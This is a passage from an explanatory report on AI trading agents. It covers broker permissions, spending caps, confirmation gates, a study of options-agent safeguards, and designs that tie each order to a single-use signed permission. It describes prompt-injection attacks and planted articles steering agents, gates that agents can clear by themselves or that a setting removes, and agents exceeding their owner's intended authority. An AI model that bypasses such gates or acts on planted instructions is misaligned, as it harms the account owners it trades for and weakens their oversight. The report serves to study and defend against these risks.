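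Putting a professional between the model and the customer can make customers follow the advice more. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at a large German savings bank, with 137 customers according to HEC Paris. A machine-learning model produced advice on investing in personal loans, and bankers could change it before it reached customers. The bankers' changes left the average quality about the same, but customers followed the advice more when they knew that a banker had the final say. A further online experiment suggested that the cause was emotional trust rather than a belief that the advice was better. Customers gained from this because the advice was good, but a banker's approval would presumably make bad advice more persuasive too.

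### Many people with the same adviser

Following advice only part of the way limits the harm to each investor but does much less for the market. Suppose each of $N$ investors gives a weight of $w$ to the same model's recommendation and $1-w$ to their own opinion. If $e_i$ is investor $i$'s own error and $e_m$ is the model's, the average error across all of them is

$$\bar{e} = (1-w)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i \; + \; w\,e_m.$$

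If the investors' own errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, because some people buy too much and others too little. The model's error remains because everyone shares it. With 10,000 investors and a weight of 0.37, borrowed from the pension experiment for illustration, their own errors shrink to about 0.6 per cent of one person's typical error. The shared part stays at 37 per cent of the model's error however many investors there are.

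Users of the same model may not get the same advice. When Choi and colleagues sent an identical prompt 100 times to each of two models, GPT-4 Turbo returned its most common portfolio 32 times and GPT-4o returned its own 16 times. The models also recommended quite different levels of risk, although they had the same data and came from the same company. These differences reduce the shared error, but answers that differ in detail can still be biased in the same direction.

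In a 2024 study of AI, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, listed market correlations among the vulnerabilities that could increase systemic risk, according to Finadium's *FSB calls for review of existing regs as AI adoption accelerates*. A follow-up in October 2025 looked closely at firms' reliance on a few outside suppliers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025). A-Team Insight wrote that the board still planned to study areas where market behaviour might become correlated. In June 2026 the FSB proposed 12 practices for financial firms, covering human oversight and concentration among suppliers, as Orrick (2026) summarized. By August its chair was stressing both cyber risk from frontier AI and the use of borrowed money in markets in a letter to G20 finance ministers, according to the FSB's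 summary (2026).

Regulators regard correlated AI trading as a plausible risk, but these reports don't establish that it has caused a crash. Sury points to the summer of 2025, when funds that bet on some shares and against others lost an estimated 4 per cent in under two months while broad markets rose 8 per cent. He uses this to show what happens when many funds hold similar positions, and does not blame language models.

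A sign-off at each firm won't necessarily prevent this. A committee can judge whether a trade suits its own fund, but it usually can't see that 40 other committees are approving the same trade. Firms with their own data have some protection. Tushara Fernando, Man Group's head of data and AI, expects some datasets to go from being sources of profit to being risks once everybody uses them.

### Time, a record and someone to answer for the trade

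The main reply to these worries is that advice leaves time to think, a record of the reasons, and a person accountable for the decision. How much these help depends on who receives the advice.

Man Group typically holds its positions for days, weeks or months, so its committee has time to examine a proposal properly. An owner with a heavily leveraged position may have only minutes. Even when people have time, they may not use it. Investors in the fund experiment could send their adviser up to ten messages, but the most common number was one.

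A record mainly helps people find out later what went wrong. AlphaGPT's written explanation also gives the committee something to test before it approves a rule. But an explanation doesn't necessarily make a reader more careful. Choi and colleagues gave half their participants a short rationale with the recommendation and found no reliable change in how far they followed the advice.

Accountability works best when the person who approves a trade has to justify it to someone else. Collier said that Man Group, which has a legal duty to its clients, never wants to explain a trade by saying "The AI did it." Private investors already bear their own losses, and using an AI adviser doesn't require them to explain their trades to anyone.

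The reply is therefore fairly convincing for a committee that has weeks to decide, has its own data and regularly rejects proposals, but weak for someone who gets a recommendation on a phone and taps "buy". That person could at least write down what they would trade, and how much, before opening the recommendation. The pension experiment suggests this might help, but it had no comparison group that saw the advice first.

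## What brokers let an AI agent do

An agent needs a connection to a brokerage account to place trades, and the broker decides which of the agent's requests to accept. A limit on the broker's servers is more reliable than one in the owner's code, because it still applies if the agent misbehaves or that code has a bug. Most brokerage connections for agents are new. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) dates the launches at Public, Robinhood and Coinbase to between 31 March and 11 June 2026.

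A broker can issue a read-only credential, confine the agent to a separate account, cap its spending, restrict the products it can trade, or require confirmation before each order. Brokers combine these controls very differently, and in some cases the customer, or even the agent, can bypass them.

### Reading, trading and moving money

Coinbase, a US crypto exchange that also offers shares and futures, makes it fairly easy to separate sensing from execution. Its servers check every request against the permissions the customer approved when connecting the agent. Reading balances and prices requires read access, while placing orders or moving funds requires write access. Developers who use its command-line tool can make the same division with API keys, because a key without the Trade permission cannot place an order. An owner could therefore give the sensing component a key without that permission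 and the execution component a key with it.

Robinhood restricts what an agent can trade much more than what it can read. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can trade only in a dedicated account, but it can read all of the customer's accounts, including account numbers, holdings and order history. The dedicated account protects the customer's other money from a bad trade but does not protect their privacy, because an agent with $500 to trade may still see a retirement account worth $500,000. Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, warns that data shared with an AI provider leaves Robinhood's security environment and falls under that provider's terms.

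Coinbase also recommends a separate portfolio, funded with only what the customer is willing to risk. But separate portfolios work only for spot crypto, meaning coins bought outright, and US futures are available only in the customer's default portfolio. Futures are riskier than spot crypto, yet a customer who wants an agent to trade them has to give it access to the default portfolio.

Charles Schwab, which holds $13.33 trillion of clients' assets, is moving more slowly. On 15 October 2026, it described a limited pilot in which traders can connect one AI model through an MCP layer that Schwab runs, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026). Schwab manages authentication, bars the model from moving clients' money and blocks unauthorized agents that try to sign in on a client's behalf. Without that block, an agent that logged in as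 the customer could bypass the MCP layer's permissions.

EconoTimes does not say whether the model in Schwab's pilot can place orders. A ban on moving money would prevent a gift like Lobstar Wilde's, but not trading losses like GPT-5's in Alpha Arena.

Coinbase also doesn't let agents withdraw crypto or cash, except to buy research from a curated list of data providers, at up to 5 USDC (a token worth about a dollar) per payment. The customer can tell the agent how much to spend in total, but Coinbase warns that its servers don't enforce this limit. An agent that ignored a $20 budget could buy 100 reports at $5 each unless another account control stopped it.

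### Spending limits at Coinbase

Coinbase launched its agent connection before its spending caps were ready. The Defiant reported at the time that limits on trade size and total spending would follow. Bulusu (2026) reported on 12 November, in *Coinbase rolls out server-enforced guardrails for agentic trading*, that customers could now set trading limits and choose product permissions.

By December 2026, a Coinbase customer could set one maximum for a single order and another for the total of all orders over the past 24 hours. Coinbase's servers check every new or edited order against both. With limits of $500 and $1,000, for example, an agent that has placed orders for $500 and $300 cannot place another for $250, because the total would reach $1,050. Coinbase refuses any order it cannot value. A limit of zero pauses all of the agent's orders. The agent can look up its limits but cannot change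 them.

The main weakness is that there is no cap by default; the customer has to set one. Coinbase also values an order when the agent submits it, so if the price rises before the purchase, an order to buy a fixed quantity at the market price can cost more than the limit. An order to spend a fixed number of dollars avoids this.

The limits do not apply when an agent closes a position, or to stop-loss and take-profit exits attached to an order. The exemption keeps the limits from trapping the owner in a losing position, but it also means they don't restrain an agent that closes every position because of a false story.

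A cap on the value of an order also limits the loss on shares or coins bought without borrowing, because their price cannot fall below zero. With short positions and many options trades, the loss can exceed the cap, because it may be many times the cash exchanged at the start.

### Confirmation steps and who can skip them

A confirmation step adds a second participant only if the agent cannot complete it alone. Interactive Brokers and TradeStation meet this test, according to the documentation reviewed in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, October 2026), a study of options-trading agents. At Interactive Brokers, the model drafts an instruction, and the customer reviews and submits it in a separate tab. TradeStation sends no trade without the customer's explicit approval. In *AuthorityLens*'s terms, $m = 2$ at both brokers.

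tastytrade, a broker that specializes in options, has a step that looks similar. The agent first submits its order as a dry run and receives a token, which it must send back with the real order within 60 seconds. But the same agent requests the token and uses it, so $m$ is still 1. The check confirms that the two requests match, which may catch a careless mistake, but it does not bring in anyone else.

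Alpaca's official MCP server has no confirmation step for options. Its order tool posts the order straight to the broker.

Robinhood's arrangement changed during 2026. In June, Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed one tool for simulating a share order and seeing any warnings, and another for placing it. If a customer had told the agent not to ask for approval, it could place trades without the customer confirming them. By late October, Robinhood was advertising approval of each trade as the default setting. It still warned that an agent may trade without the customer's direct input on each transaction, and it did not say whether the default covers outside agents connected through MCP as well as those set up in its own app.

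At Coinbase, whether customers are asked to confirm an order depends partly on which AI app they use. In Coinbase's tests, Claude previewed an order and asked for confirmation in the chat, while ChatGPT placed it in one turn. The desktop version of Claude refused most of the orders that the web version would place. This behavior comes from the apps and models, so an update could change it without any action by Coinbase.

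| Broker | Confirmation of each order | Who can skip or clear it | Main limit that the broker enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwab (pilot) | Not announced | Not announced | No moving of clients' money |
| Robinhood | On by default | The customer | Trades only in a dedicated account; no uncovered options |
| Coinbase | Varies by AI app | Depends on the app | Spending caps, if the customer sets them; no withdrawals |
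| Interactive Brokers | Required | Nobody | The account's own options permissions |
| TradeStation | Required | Nobody | The account's own trading permissions |
| tastytrade | Dry run and token | The agent | The account's own options permissions |
| Alpaca | None for options | Nothing to skip | No uncovered options |

An *uncovered* option is one sold without holding anything that would limit the loss. Alpaca rejects these orders from every customer, so an agent there can trade without anyone's approval but cannot open the most dangerous positions. Interactive Brokers requires customers to approve every order, but they can approve any order their account permits, including uncovered calls at the highest options level.

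Third-party software can weaken a confirmation step further. schwab-mcp, an unofficial program that connects AI applications to Schwab accounts, asks for approval of each order through the chat service Discord. But its documentation describes a setting, named after the phrase "Jesus take the wheel", that removes this approval step.

### Twenty-six options systems on two scales

Wang and Saxena wanted to know how much damage options agents could do with the access they have. They ran six searches on the code-sharing site GitHub and found 765 projects. A keyword filter reduced these to 468. After reading those, they kept 215 in which a language model makes, proposes or checks options decisions. The projects they rejected after reading included 114 that were not trading systems, 52 options bots that used no language model in the decision, and 46 copies of projects already counted.

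They then scored 26 systems in depth, 14 of them from the 215 projects and the rest from brokers' documentation, academic papers and further searches. The sample includes all eight brokers' agent interfaces they found, both academic systems, and all seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). They picked the other nine by hand to cover unusual designs.

Each system received a score for autonomy, from A0 to A4, and another for write scope, from W0 to W4. The table shows how many systems are at each level.

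| Level | Autonomy (A) | Systems | Write scope (W) | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model only advises | 4 | Read-only | 4 |
| 1 | The model can only veto | 2 | Buying options | 1 |
| 2 | A person approves every order | 3 | Spreads with a limited loss | 2 |
| 3 | Orders go out automatically, and any gate is optional or one the agent can pass by itself | 7 | Selling options backed by shares or cash | 5 |
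| 4 | No gate | 10 | Selling uncovered options | 14 |

The two scores together determine the worst loss the model can cause. The buyer of an option can lose only the price paid for it, called the premium. The seller collects the premium but may have to buy shares for well above their market value, or deliver shares for much less than they are worth. If the seller has to deliver shares they do not own, the loss has no upper limit, because a share price can rise indefinitely.

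Thirteen of the 26 systems, including six of the eight broker interfaces, let the agent take positions with unlimited potential loss. This count excludes Theta Desk, which can also sell uncovered options, because its model can only veto trades. Ten of the 13 have no gate on such positions, or have one that the agent can clear or a setting can remove.

Of the 22 systems that can place orders, 17 do not require a human step. Three always need a person's approval, and the other two are veto-only systems, in which ordinary code decides what to send.

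Ten of the 22 enforce what Wang and Saxena call a pre-trade limit outside the model, but their definition is broad enough to include a mandatory human approval. Interactive Brokers, TradeStation and one of the open-source systems qualify because they require that approval. The only other broker among the ten is tastytrade. Its inclusion is hard to reconcile with the study's remark that an agent can clear tastytrade's only order-level gate by itself.

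Including the hand-picked systems also makes the field look better protected. Six of the ten limits belong to the seven hand-picked systems that can trade, while only four of the other 15 that can trade have one. Without the hand-picked group, the share of systems that can reach an unlimited loss rises from 13 of 26 to 11 of 17.

Three broker interfaces, from OKX, Public and Webull, have no gate, allow uncovered selling and enforce no limit outside the model. Webull's code contains limits on the value and quantity of an order, but neither of the two routines that check options orders calls them. Someone who read only the feature list would probably think the limits worked.

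The most popular projects did not enforce the most safeguards. Wang and Saxena looked for 18, and the two systems that enforced the most, eight each, had zero and three stars on GitHub. No broker interface enforced more than three. lumibot, a trading platform with 2,086 stars, had 17 of the 18 in some form, but almost all were either instructions to the model or settings a user could leave off.

Protection against bad information is even weaker. None of the 26 systems authenticates its text sources or checks market prices against an independent feed. Eight have some safeguard for their text sources, but it depends on the model following an instruction or on something similarly optional.

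These scores are based on developers' documentation. Wang and Saxena did not place orders or attack running systems, and live systems may have undocumented protections. They also scored the most permissive setup that each design allows. For instance, they scored Interactive Brokers as allowing unlimited losses because its highest options level permits uncovered calls, although a customer without that approval could not sell them. One person scored the initial systems, and a language model helped to score the 13 added later. No second person scored the systems independently, so agreement between scorers was not measured.

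The number of projects is also a poor measure of how many people use such agents. Of the 215 eligible projects, 129 appeared in the two weeks around one hackathon that Alpaca helped to run, and 161 had no stars. Wang and Saxena found no public report of a real loss caused by an autonomous options agent. The broker interfaces are the more worrying part of the sample because each one reaches every customer who switches it on.

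### How a $400 risk becomes $9,900

A *put* gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, called the strike, until an expiry date. The seller has to buy the shares at that price if the buyer exercises the right. Suppose a share trades a little above $100 and an agent expects it to stay there. The agent sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys another with a strike of $95 and the same expiry date. After paying for the second put, it keeps $1 per share, or $100 in total.

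Traders call the combination a bull put spread. If the share price at expiry is $S$, the profit in dollars is

$$100\,\bigl[\,1 - \max(100 - S,\ 0) + \max(95 - S,\ 0)\,\bigr].$$

The first $\max$ term is what the agent owes on the put it sold, and the second is what it receives from the put it bought. Once the share price is below $95, the bought put gains a dollar for every further dollar the sold put loses, so the total loss cannot exceed $(5 - 1) \times 100 = \$400$.

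If the order goes out without the $95 put, the second $\max$ term disappears and the loss keeps growing as the share price falls, reaching $(100 - 1) \times 100 = \$9{,}900$ when the share is worthless.

| Share price at expiry | Profit or loss with both puts | Profit or loss without the $95 put |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | +$100 | +$100 |
| $97 | −$200 | −$200 |
| $95 | −$400 | −$400 |
| $90 | −$400 | −$900 |
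| $70 | −$400 | −$2,900 |
| $0 | −$400 | −$9,900 |

Wang and Saxena give the figures of $400 and $9,900, keeping the $1 the same in both cases for simplicity. An agent that never bought the $95 put would not have paid for it, so its worst loss would be slightly below $9,900.

Both positions are bets that the share will not fall much below $100, and both earn $100 if that is right. Their results are identical at any price above $95, so an owner could run the riskier version for months without noticing a difference in the account, and then lose 25 times as much as planned if the company collapsed.

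A cap on order size doesn't catch the missing put, because the order is still for one contract. A spending limit doesn't catch it either, because the order still brings in cash. If the gate adds up the value of the puts in an order, the dangerous order even looks smaller, because it contains only one.

A person approving the trade could easily miss it too. The request shows the sale of one put, for a premium, on a share that the customer expects to hold its value. Nothing on it is false or unusual, so to spot the problem the customer has to notice that a line is missing and know what that line was for. Mandatory approval at Interactive Brokers or TradeStation therefore prevents the agent from acting alone, but it does not limit how much one approved order can lose.

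A gate that calculates the worst loss from all the parts of the order does catch it. For options with the same expiry date, the profit follows a straight line between one strike and the next, so the code only has to calculate the profit at a share price of zero and at each strike. It must also check whether the order sells more *calls* (rights to buy shares) than the account's purchased calls and shares can cover, because the loss would then grow without limit as the price rises. With a maximum loss of $500 per order, the gate would accept the spread and reject the single put.

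Of the 22 systems that can trade, only four calculate and enforce a maximum loss before opening a position. The 13 that can incur an unlimited loss all lack this check.

The code should also check each put separately. If the broker handles the two puts as separate orders, the sale may go through before the purchase, or the agent may later close the protective put first. Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers calculate the worst loss for the whole order and for each put alone. alpaca-options-agent avoids the problem by sending both puts as a single order.

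Alpaca and Robinhood ban uncovered options, but both allow a customer to sell a put if the account holds enough cash to buy the shares. An account with $10,000 in cash could therefore sell the $100 put alone and lose the same $9,900 if the company failed. The ban ensures that the account can pay for the loss without making the loss smaller. Keeping little money in the agent's account does limit the loss, because an account holding $2,000 could not back that put.

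Where a broker permits uncovered selling, keeping a small balance does not reliably limit losses. In 2018, a fund run by people sold uncovered options on natural gas, and the price of gas jumped by 18 per cent. The fund told about 290 clients that their balances were gone and that they might also owe their broker money.

### FINRA's warnings

US brokers must approve a customer for particular kinds of options trade before the customer can make them, under a rule of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers. The broker reviews the customer's finances and experience. Most of the broker interfaces in the study then apply the customer's approval to the agent, although the review doesn't cover the software that will place the orders.

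Wang and Saxena propose that brokers treat the agent as a separate party with its own approval level, which would exclude uncovered selling unless the customer grants it through a channel that the agent can't use. This would remove the possibility of an unlimited loss from six of the eight broker interfaces without any change to the agents. It would also stop some experienced customers from automating strategies they understand, though they could apply for the higher level. The protection would depend on how carefully brokers review those applications. In 2021, FINRA found that Robinhood had been approving customers for options trading through "option account approval bots", with limited oversight by the staff responsible.

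FINRA warns in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond "the user's actual or intended scope and authority".

An agent's actual authority can differ from what its owner intended. If Robinhood's servers accept an agent's orders in only one account, the agent cannot trade in the others, however it behaves. But an owner who wants only protected spreads, and who connects the agent to an account approved for uncovered options, has given it more authority than intended. If the agent sells a put without buying another for protection, it breaks no rule that the broker's computers can check. Broker permissions can keep an agent within its intended authority only if the owner can make them equally narrow. At tastytrade and TradeStation, the customer's existing permissions set the agent's limits.

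Greg Ruppert, a FINRA executive, returned to these risks in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, after FINRA's staff had talked to brokers about their use of agents. He lists "trade execution agents" among six types of agent that firms are beginning to explore. He was writing mainly about agents that firms run themselves, so his observations apply less directly to one that a customer connects from outside. His observations also create no new requirements, and FINRA's position is that its existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses.

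### Congress's questions to the SEC

In a letter of 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of the US House of Representatives put 13 questions about agentic trading to Paul Atkins, the chair of the SEC, and requested written answers by 31 July (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They noted that brokers had begun by offering agents a limited range of trades, and they expected options, cryptocurrency and futures to follow. Robinhood opened agentic options trading to all its US customers in July.

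The lawmakers asked whether a broker's legal duties, including supervising trading and seeking the best available terms for an order, shrink when a customer uses an outside agent. They also asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser. Brokers' current terms tend to place responsibility on the customer. Robinhood, for example, states that it does not supervise, monitor or audit the agents that customers connect, and that customers bear all the risk of the orders they place.

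Another question was whether the SEC had required or recommended particular safeguards. The examples were limits on funding, positions and order size, approval procedures, transaction logs, ways for customers to dispute trades, and restrictions on the customer data that models can see. The list does not include a maximum loss calculated from the whole order, and the order-size limits and approvals it does include would both let the unprotected put through. SEC Rule 15c3-5 already requires brokers with direct market access to run certain checks before an order goes out.

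In their letter, Foster and Sherman also asked whether the SEC had assessed the risk of agents trading on invented, outdated or manipulated information, on rumours from social media, or after a prompt injection. They asked about herding, in which agents built on similar data all make the same trade. Finally, they asked whether the SEC's existing powers are sufficient or Congress needs to pass new laws.

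The blogger elmerdata.ai (2026) could find no published reply from the SEC by 13 August, two weeks after the deadline (*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*). The SEC appears not to have answered publicly since.

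## Giving authority to one order at a time

A broker's permissions apply to every order an agent sends until the customer changes them. An agent allowed to place $500 orders can do so at any time, including just after reading a planted story. *SoK* (2026), a review of security for agents that buy and pay for things, recommends tying an agent's permissions to a narrow task instead of giving it standing authority over a wallet or account.

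The narrowest useful task is a single order. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) describes a design in which the model can propose a trade but never holds lasting permission to make one. Code outside the model issues a signed permission for each order it accepts, and each permission works once and expires soon. The design builds on the reference monitor, applying it to financial actions that a model proposes.

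### Fifty shares, from proposal to permission

Suppose the strategy component wants 50 shares of the chipmaker at no more than $101 each. In this design, the order would go through these steps:

1. The agent fills in a typed proposal, which Gong and colleagues call a *financial action intent*. It names the agent, the mandate it is acting under, the share, the side, the quantity, the price limit and the broker.
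2. Separate code checks that the agent is registered for this kind of work, that its mandate is still in force and covers the share, and that the policy version is current. It also checks that $5,050 is within the limits and that a person has approved the order if the policy requires it.
3. The code returns either a permission or a refusal. Both come with a fixed reason code, such as one meaning "over limit".
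4. The permission contains a fingerprint of the order, an expiry time and a number that works only once. The code signs all of this with a private key that the agent cannot reach.
5. The execution component checks the permission against the order it has received.
6. If everything matches, it marks the number as used and accepts the order for sending, as one indivisible step.

The fingerprint is a *hash*, a short string that a program calculates from the text of the order. Changing a single digit of the order produces a different hash. Let $I$ be the order that arrives and $h(I)$ its hash. The permission contains the hash of the approved order, $h_0$, an expiry time $e$ and a single-use number $n$, and $U$ is the list of numbers already used. The execution component accepts the order at time $t$ only if the signature is genuine and

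$$h(I)=h_0, \qquad t<e, \qquad n\notin U.$$

The permission must belong to exactly this order, must not have expired, and must not have been used before. If the checking code can't read something it needs, such as the current policy, it refuses the order or passes it to a person.

European payment rules already require something similar. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires the code that authorizes an online payment to be specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either one invalidates the code.

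### Fifty shares become five hundred

Suppose a bug or an attacker changes the quantity to 500 after the approval, which raises the cost to as much as $50,500. The execution component hashes the order it receives. The permission contains the hash of the 50-share order, so the hashes don't match and the component rejects the order.

An attacker could write the new hash into the permission, but the signature would then be wrong, and only the checking code has the key to make a valid one. Sending the original order twice also fails, because the first purchase used up the number. Someone who steals the permission can therefore only buy the 50 shares the code already approved, and only before the permission expires. tastytrade's confirmation token looks similar, but the agent gets it just by asking for a dry run.

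The permission protects only the fields that go into the hash. If a developer left out the price limit, an attacker could raise it from $101 to $120 and the permission would still be valid. For the options spread that risked $400, the hash has to cover both puts, so that an order without the protective put doesn't match the permission.

When an AI agent signs a payment, the signature may not specify which order it pays for or who may submit it. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examines a sample of 26,653 signed authorizations for payments in USDC on Base, a blockchain network run by Coinbase. The signatures fixed the amount and the payee, so a thief could not redirect the money. But 98.7 per cent of the payments used a route that let anyone holding the signature submit it. That person could delay a payment, or present it as payment for a second request at the same price.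 The study measured this exposure and did not look for actual abuse. Its proposed fix, which also specifies the order and who may submit the payment, raises the network's computing fee by 25 per cent over that of a simpler restricted transfer, or about $0.00018 per payment.

A signed permission isn't always necessary. *Vibe-Trading* instead uses a standing mandate, which the user grants for one brokerage connection. The mandate sets the permitted instruments, limits on order size, exposure, leverage and daily activity, and an expiry date. A gate checks every order against it. If the gate also sends the order immediately after checking it, there is little opportunity to change the order in between. A signed permission is more useful when the order waits in a queue or passes through another program or company before reaching the broker.

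### Why a good explanation doesn't help

The proposal may include the model's reasons for the trade, along with the sources and data it used. Gong and colleagues keep the reasons to help people diagnose mistakes later, but the checking code doesn't use them. Two proposals that differ only in their reasons get the same result.

The same process produces the model's trades and its reasons for them. If a planted article leads the model to buy, the model's explanation will probably be persuasive too, so the article can also influence any check that gives weight to explanations. STEWARD's rule against a second sale on the same day has this weakness.

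The official explanation is the reason code and the list of rules the order passed or failed. Anyone with the same proposal, policy and account data can rerun the check and get the same result. The explanation shows why the system allowed the trade, but not why the trade was a good idea.

The other fields can still be false, so the checking code has to get figures such as the current holding from the broker, not from the proposal.

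### What the 48 scenarios tested

Gong and colleagues compared three versions of the system on 48 fixed scenarios, 12 in each of four areas of finance. One version let the agent reach the execution software directly. Another ran common checks beforehand but had no permission tied to the order. The third was the full design.

| Scenario | Number | Accepted with direct access | Accepted with checks but no bound permission | Accepted by the full design |
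|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount too large, asset not allowed, mandate expired or approval missing | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Out-of-date policy | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Planted instruction | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Recipient or payment route changed after the check | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Approved action sent a second time | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| All unauthorized actions | 36 | 36 | 20 | 0 |
| Legitimate actions | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

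The remaining four scenarios concerned payments for a service that never arrived. The full design kept these open, while the other two versions marked them as complete.

Ordinary checks stopped 16 of the 36 unauthorized actions without any signed permission. Of the 20 that got past them, the bound, single-use permission stopped 12 (the eight changes after approval and the four repeats). The full design refused the other eight before it issued a permission, because its checking code used the current policy and ran where planted text could not override it. A well-built gate could also refuse those eight without signing anything. None of the changes after approval altered an amount, but the same hash comparison would catch a change from 50 shares to 500.

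This is good evidence that the mechanism works as specified, but not that it would keep a real trading system safe. The tests did not use a language model. The researchers wrote the scenarios, the two weaker versions and the full design, and they note that rates of exactly 0 or 100 per cent are expected when a mechanism is either compulsory or missing. Code that always rejects a used number will reject one in all four tests, and running more tests would not change that rate.

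The 20 accepted actions also don't show how often models break rules in their prompts, because no model read a prompt. The result is easy to misread because Gong and colleagues call the middle version "prompt policy", and *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes it as an agent with rules in its prompt.

The tests also left out stolen signing keys, collusion, a compromised checking program and many orders arriving at once. Eight legitimate cases are far too few to show how often the design would block a trade the account's owner wanted. Real accounts also produce awkward situations, such as a share changing its ticker symbol or an order filling only in part, and someone has to write a rule for each.

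### When the limits change before the order goes out

A permission can match its order and still be out of date. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives an example from trading. The system approves an order and queues it. Before the order leaves, new evidence about the agent or the market causes the system to reduce the agent's trading limit. Shajari's design numbers each version of the agent's authority. In this example, the approval belongs to version 41, but the agent is now on version 42. The software that sends orders therefore rejects the old approval, and the order has to go through the whole check again.

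Security engineers call this gap "time of check to time of use". *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study of 66 tasks in which agents acted on information that had changed since they checked it. Rewriting prompts, monitoring for changes and merging tools reduced the share of runs with this flaw only from 12 to 8 per cent.

Gong and colleagues' four conditions don't include rechecking the account or the market. A short expiry limits the problem, but a share price can move a lot in 60 seconds. SAGE-Fin, which Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Context Is Not Authority*, repeats the relevant checks just before the order goes out. If the market has become too volatile or the account has lost too much since the approval, the permission is no longer valid.

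Tang and colleagues tested this on 616 cases they wrote themselves, 587 of which their full rules barred. A version that checked only when issuing the permission let through 61 of the barred cases. The full version let through none, but this was guaranteed, because its own rules defined which cases were barred. Their prototype doesn't yet stop someone from using the same permission twice for the same order. Part of SAGE-Fin has run in production at a digital-asset platform, but it checked answers to customers, not trades.

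A single-use permission doesn't prevent a duplicate order when the broker's reply goes missing. Suppose the broker buys the 50 shares but its confirmation never arrives. The permission has been used, and the agent, seeing no purchase, proposes the same order again. If the new proposal passes every check, the account ends up with 100 shares. Approval links in *AllPath* (2026), another trading system, also stop working after the first attempt, even if the order fails. When a reply is missing, Vibe-Trading treats the order as unresolved and checks the broker's records before sending anything again. When it trades through Alpaca, it saves an identifier for the order before sending it, so that it can find the order later.

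### What short-lived permissions cost

Two general-purpose systems from 2026 apply the same idea to agents outside trading, and their tests include live language models. In Suresh and Gao's *AGENTCAP* (2026), a policy engine issues a signed token for each tool call, and a gateway checks the token before the tool runs. In their banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. The agent must already hold permission to read the balance. The recipient must also have support from a trusted source, such as the user's request, so an account number that appears only in a planted document fails the check.

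Suresh and Gao tested this on two collections of simulated attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. The last column gives the drop in the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks with no attack under way.

| Test and model | Successful attacks without AGENTCAP | Successful attacks with AGENTCAP | Fall in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
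| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |

Each result comes from a single run. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o changed only what the model wrote, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. Others used a field that the policy did not protect.

The checks took less than 0.2 milliseconds each, so the delay hardly matters for an agent that takes seconds or minutes to reach a decision. Losing about 7 tasks in 100, as GPT-5.4 did on AgentDojo, matters more, particularly if a lost task is an urgent sale.

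AGENTCAP's tokens are also looser than the permission for 50 shares. They name the action and the resource, such as transfers from a bank account, but not the amount. Suresh and Gao assume that the software between the agent and the gateway is trustworthy. If it isn't, the amount could change after the check.

AGENTCAP also reduces an agent's trust score after each refusal or suspicious result. With the default settings, the agent loses its write access after two of these in a row and all access after three. This limits the damage an agent under attack can do, but an attacker could also use it to shut down a trading agent by planting text that leads the agent to make a few forbidden requests. The account would then need some other way to close its positions.

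*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) ties permission more tightly to the action. The system records the complete action, the policy version and the state of whatever the action will change, then issues a permission for that record alone. If any of these later changes, the permission becomes invalid. The system also checks both the wording of the request and what the action will do. A trading version could catch an order to sell 83 shares that a stop order had already sold, because the order would now open a short position.

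In 400 coding tasks, no unauthorized action got through, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. Of the rest, 73 failed because the software could not read the model's output, 61 because the action had no authorization for its effect, and 35 because the authorized action did not solve the task. Both the models' mistakes and the checks therefore lowered the completion rate, which was 58 per cent. On AgentDojo, 204 actions went through the full process, and none were unauthorized.

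The system's record of evidence took about 677 bytes per case, and its extra step inside the model took about 0.16 milliseconds. The system cannot control the inner workings of commercial models, so with them it needs separate calls to read untrusted text and to fill in the protected fields. Requests then took roughly 9 to 15 seconds, which would be acceptable for a purchase planned over a morning but poor for an urgent exit.

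Writing the rules takes more work than running them. Santos-Grueiro's policies covered 24 kinds of endpoint, such as file writes and network requests, with 149 fields and 141 tests. An initial audit found 18 problems, including approvals in free text and fields wrongly treated as harmless. A trading system with one broker and a few order types would need far fewer rules, but an attacker could still exploit a single forgotten field.

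### A valid permission for a bad trade

Permission checks can't show whether a trade is wise. If the chipmaker's contract is fake, the order for 50 shares can still pass every check, resulting in a purchase that is authorized but mistaken.

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that code can verify that two of three named people signed a mandate, but not that they understood it or that the amount they agreed on was sensible. It can also verify who signed a statement vouching for some data, but not whether the data was accurate. They leave several financial duties to separate monitoring, including checking whether an investment suits the client, whether the client got a good price, and whether a pattern of trades amounts to market abuse. Much of that work requires comparing trades after they happen.

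A bad mandate can be more dangerous when software enforces it well, because the orders it allows go through quickly and look properly authorized. Suppose an owner caps each order at $5,100 in the mandate but forgets to cap the total. The agent can then collect twenty correctly signed permissions in a morning and put about $100,000 into one company's shares.

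## Limits that check every order before it reaches the market

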